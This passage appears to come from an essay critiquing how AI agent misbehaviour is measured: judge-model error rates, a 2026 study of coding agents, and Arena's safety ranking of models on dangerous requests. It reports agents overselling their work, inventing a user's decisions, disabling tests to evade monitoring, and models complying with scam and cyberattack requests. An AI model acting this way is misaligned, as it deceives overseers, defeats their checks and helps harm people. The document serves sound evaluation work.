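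With an average of about 3,300 sessions per model, chance would move a rate of 2% by only about half a point, and coding errors could easily matter more. Suppose a fault occurs in 2% of one model's 10,000 sessions, and a judge catches 80% of the cases but flags 1% of the sessions without the fault. It will flag 160 real cases and 98 false ones. The judge codes 98.6% of the sessions correctly, yet 38% of its flags are wrong. If it wrongly flags 2% of another model's clean sessions, that model will appear to have the fault about one point more often, even if the two behave identically. Arena's summary of the index doesn't mention a check by human coders. Such a check would help readers decide whether small differences between models are meaningful.

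Researchers in another 2026 study looked for similar behaviour in 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from a public data set and some from their own work. They studied overselling and monitor evasion. An agent oversells when it makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is. It evades monitoring when it weakens a check on its work without permission, for example by disabling a test. In the public data, they found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%.

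Their judge, Claude Opus 5, followed a long written guide, much like a codebook, with definitions, a step-by-step procedure and worked examples. In one example of severe overselling, an agent used a faulty tool to ask a user 16 questions and received an empty reply each time. It then invented the user's decisions and saved them as a record for other agents to follow. In a milder example, an agent listed a new menu link as "verified working", although it couldn't see the page, which was behind a login.

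Under the guide, the judge should also mark such borderline cases as a "tough call" if the arguments on each side are about equally strong, so that repeated judgements would split about evenly. The menu link is a tough call because the agent had written the link itself and had good reason to think it would appear. An ordinary yes/no code treats this case and the invented decisions alike. With the extra label, researchers can report the rate with and without the borderline cases, and have people review those cases first.

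The label is only as reliable as the judge's estimate of its own uncertainty, and models are often overconfident. Researchers could test it by having two people code the same sessions, some with the label and some without. If the coders disagree no more often on the labeled sessions than on the others, the label isn't identifying the difficult cases.

The team reviewed many severe flags by hand and had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue against each one before deciding whether to keep it. They also compared the judge with a small set of sessions they had labelled themselves, but published no measure of agreement. Most of this checking targeted false alarms, so it would remove some wrongly flagged sessions but find few that the judge had missed. The published rates may therefore be too low.

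Two other features of the data make the rates harder to interpret. Almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion came from a single user, whose projects had unusually explicit rules about reviewing code, and the rate would have been much lower without that user. The sessions for each model also came from different users and tasks, so the team warns against comparing models. Agent Arena's random assignment would solve that problem. The study's published guide lets outsiders see exactly what the judge counted, and the Alignment Index needs a similar guide.

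People could check a rare fault without reading too many sessions. If 2% of 8,600 sessions carry a severe flag, they could read all 172. They would also need to read a random sample of the unflagged sessions to look for missed cases. If they read 500 of these and found no severe fault, the true rate among unflagged sessions would very probably be below 0.6%. Missed cases could then add at most about 0.6 points to the overall rate, which is still almost a third of the original 2%.

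### A ranking without voters

Arena's newest ranking, a safety ranking for agents, is very close to an audit. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, describes the preview Arena published on 3 December. Arena selected 735 dangerous requests involving cyberattacks, scams and invasions of privacy from 180,000 real conversations. Fifteen open-weight models each attempted every request five times in a sealed environment without internet access. Other models graded whether each attempt had helped with the request, and visitors did not vote on the results.

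The models complied in about 15% of runs on average, ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. They complied more often with scams (18.9%) than with cyberattacks (11.6%). These are absolute rates, like an audit's results.

On average, models complied with 28.8% of the requests at least once in five attempts. The five runs appear to have been separate, so models had more chances to comply but were not under pressure to give way, although 凤凰网科技 presents the result as the effect of repeated asking. If the runs had been statistically independent, a 15% compliance rate per run would have led to compliance at least once on about 56% of requests. The actual figure is much lower because models tended to respond to the same request in the same way each time, so the repeated runs add fairly little information.

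The hardest cases for a grader are probably those where the model acted first and refused afterwards. According to 凤凰网科技, this happened in 29.5% of cases. The first action might be as harmless as opening a folder, or it might do most of what the user asked. If the grade depends only on the final refusal, the 15% could be much too low. The news report includes no comparison between the grades and human codes. Two people could code a few hundred randomly chosen runs, using a written rule for partial help. Arena could then use their codes to correct the rates before it extends the ranking to the commercial models it plans to test next.
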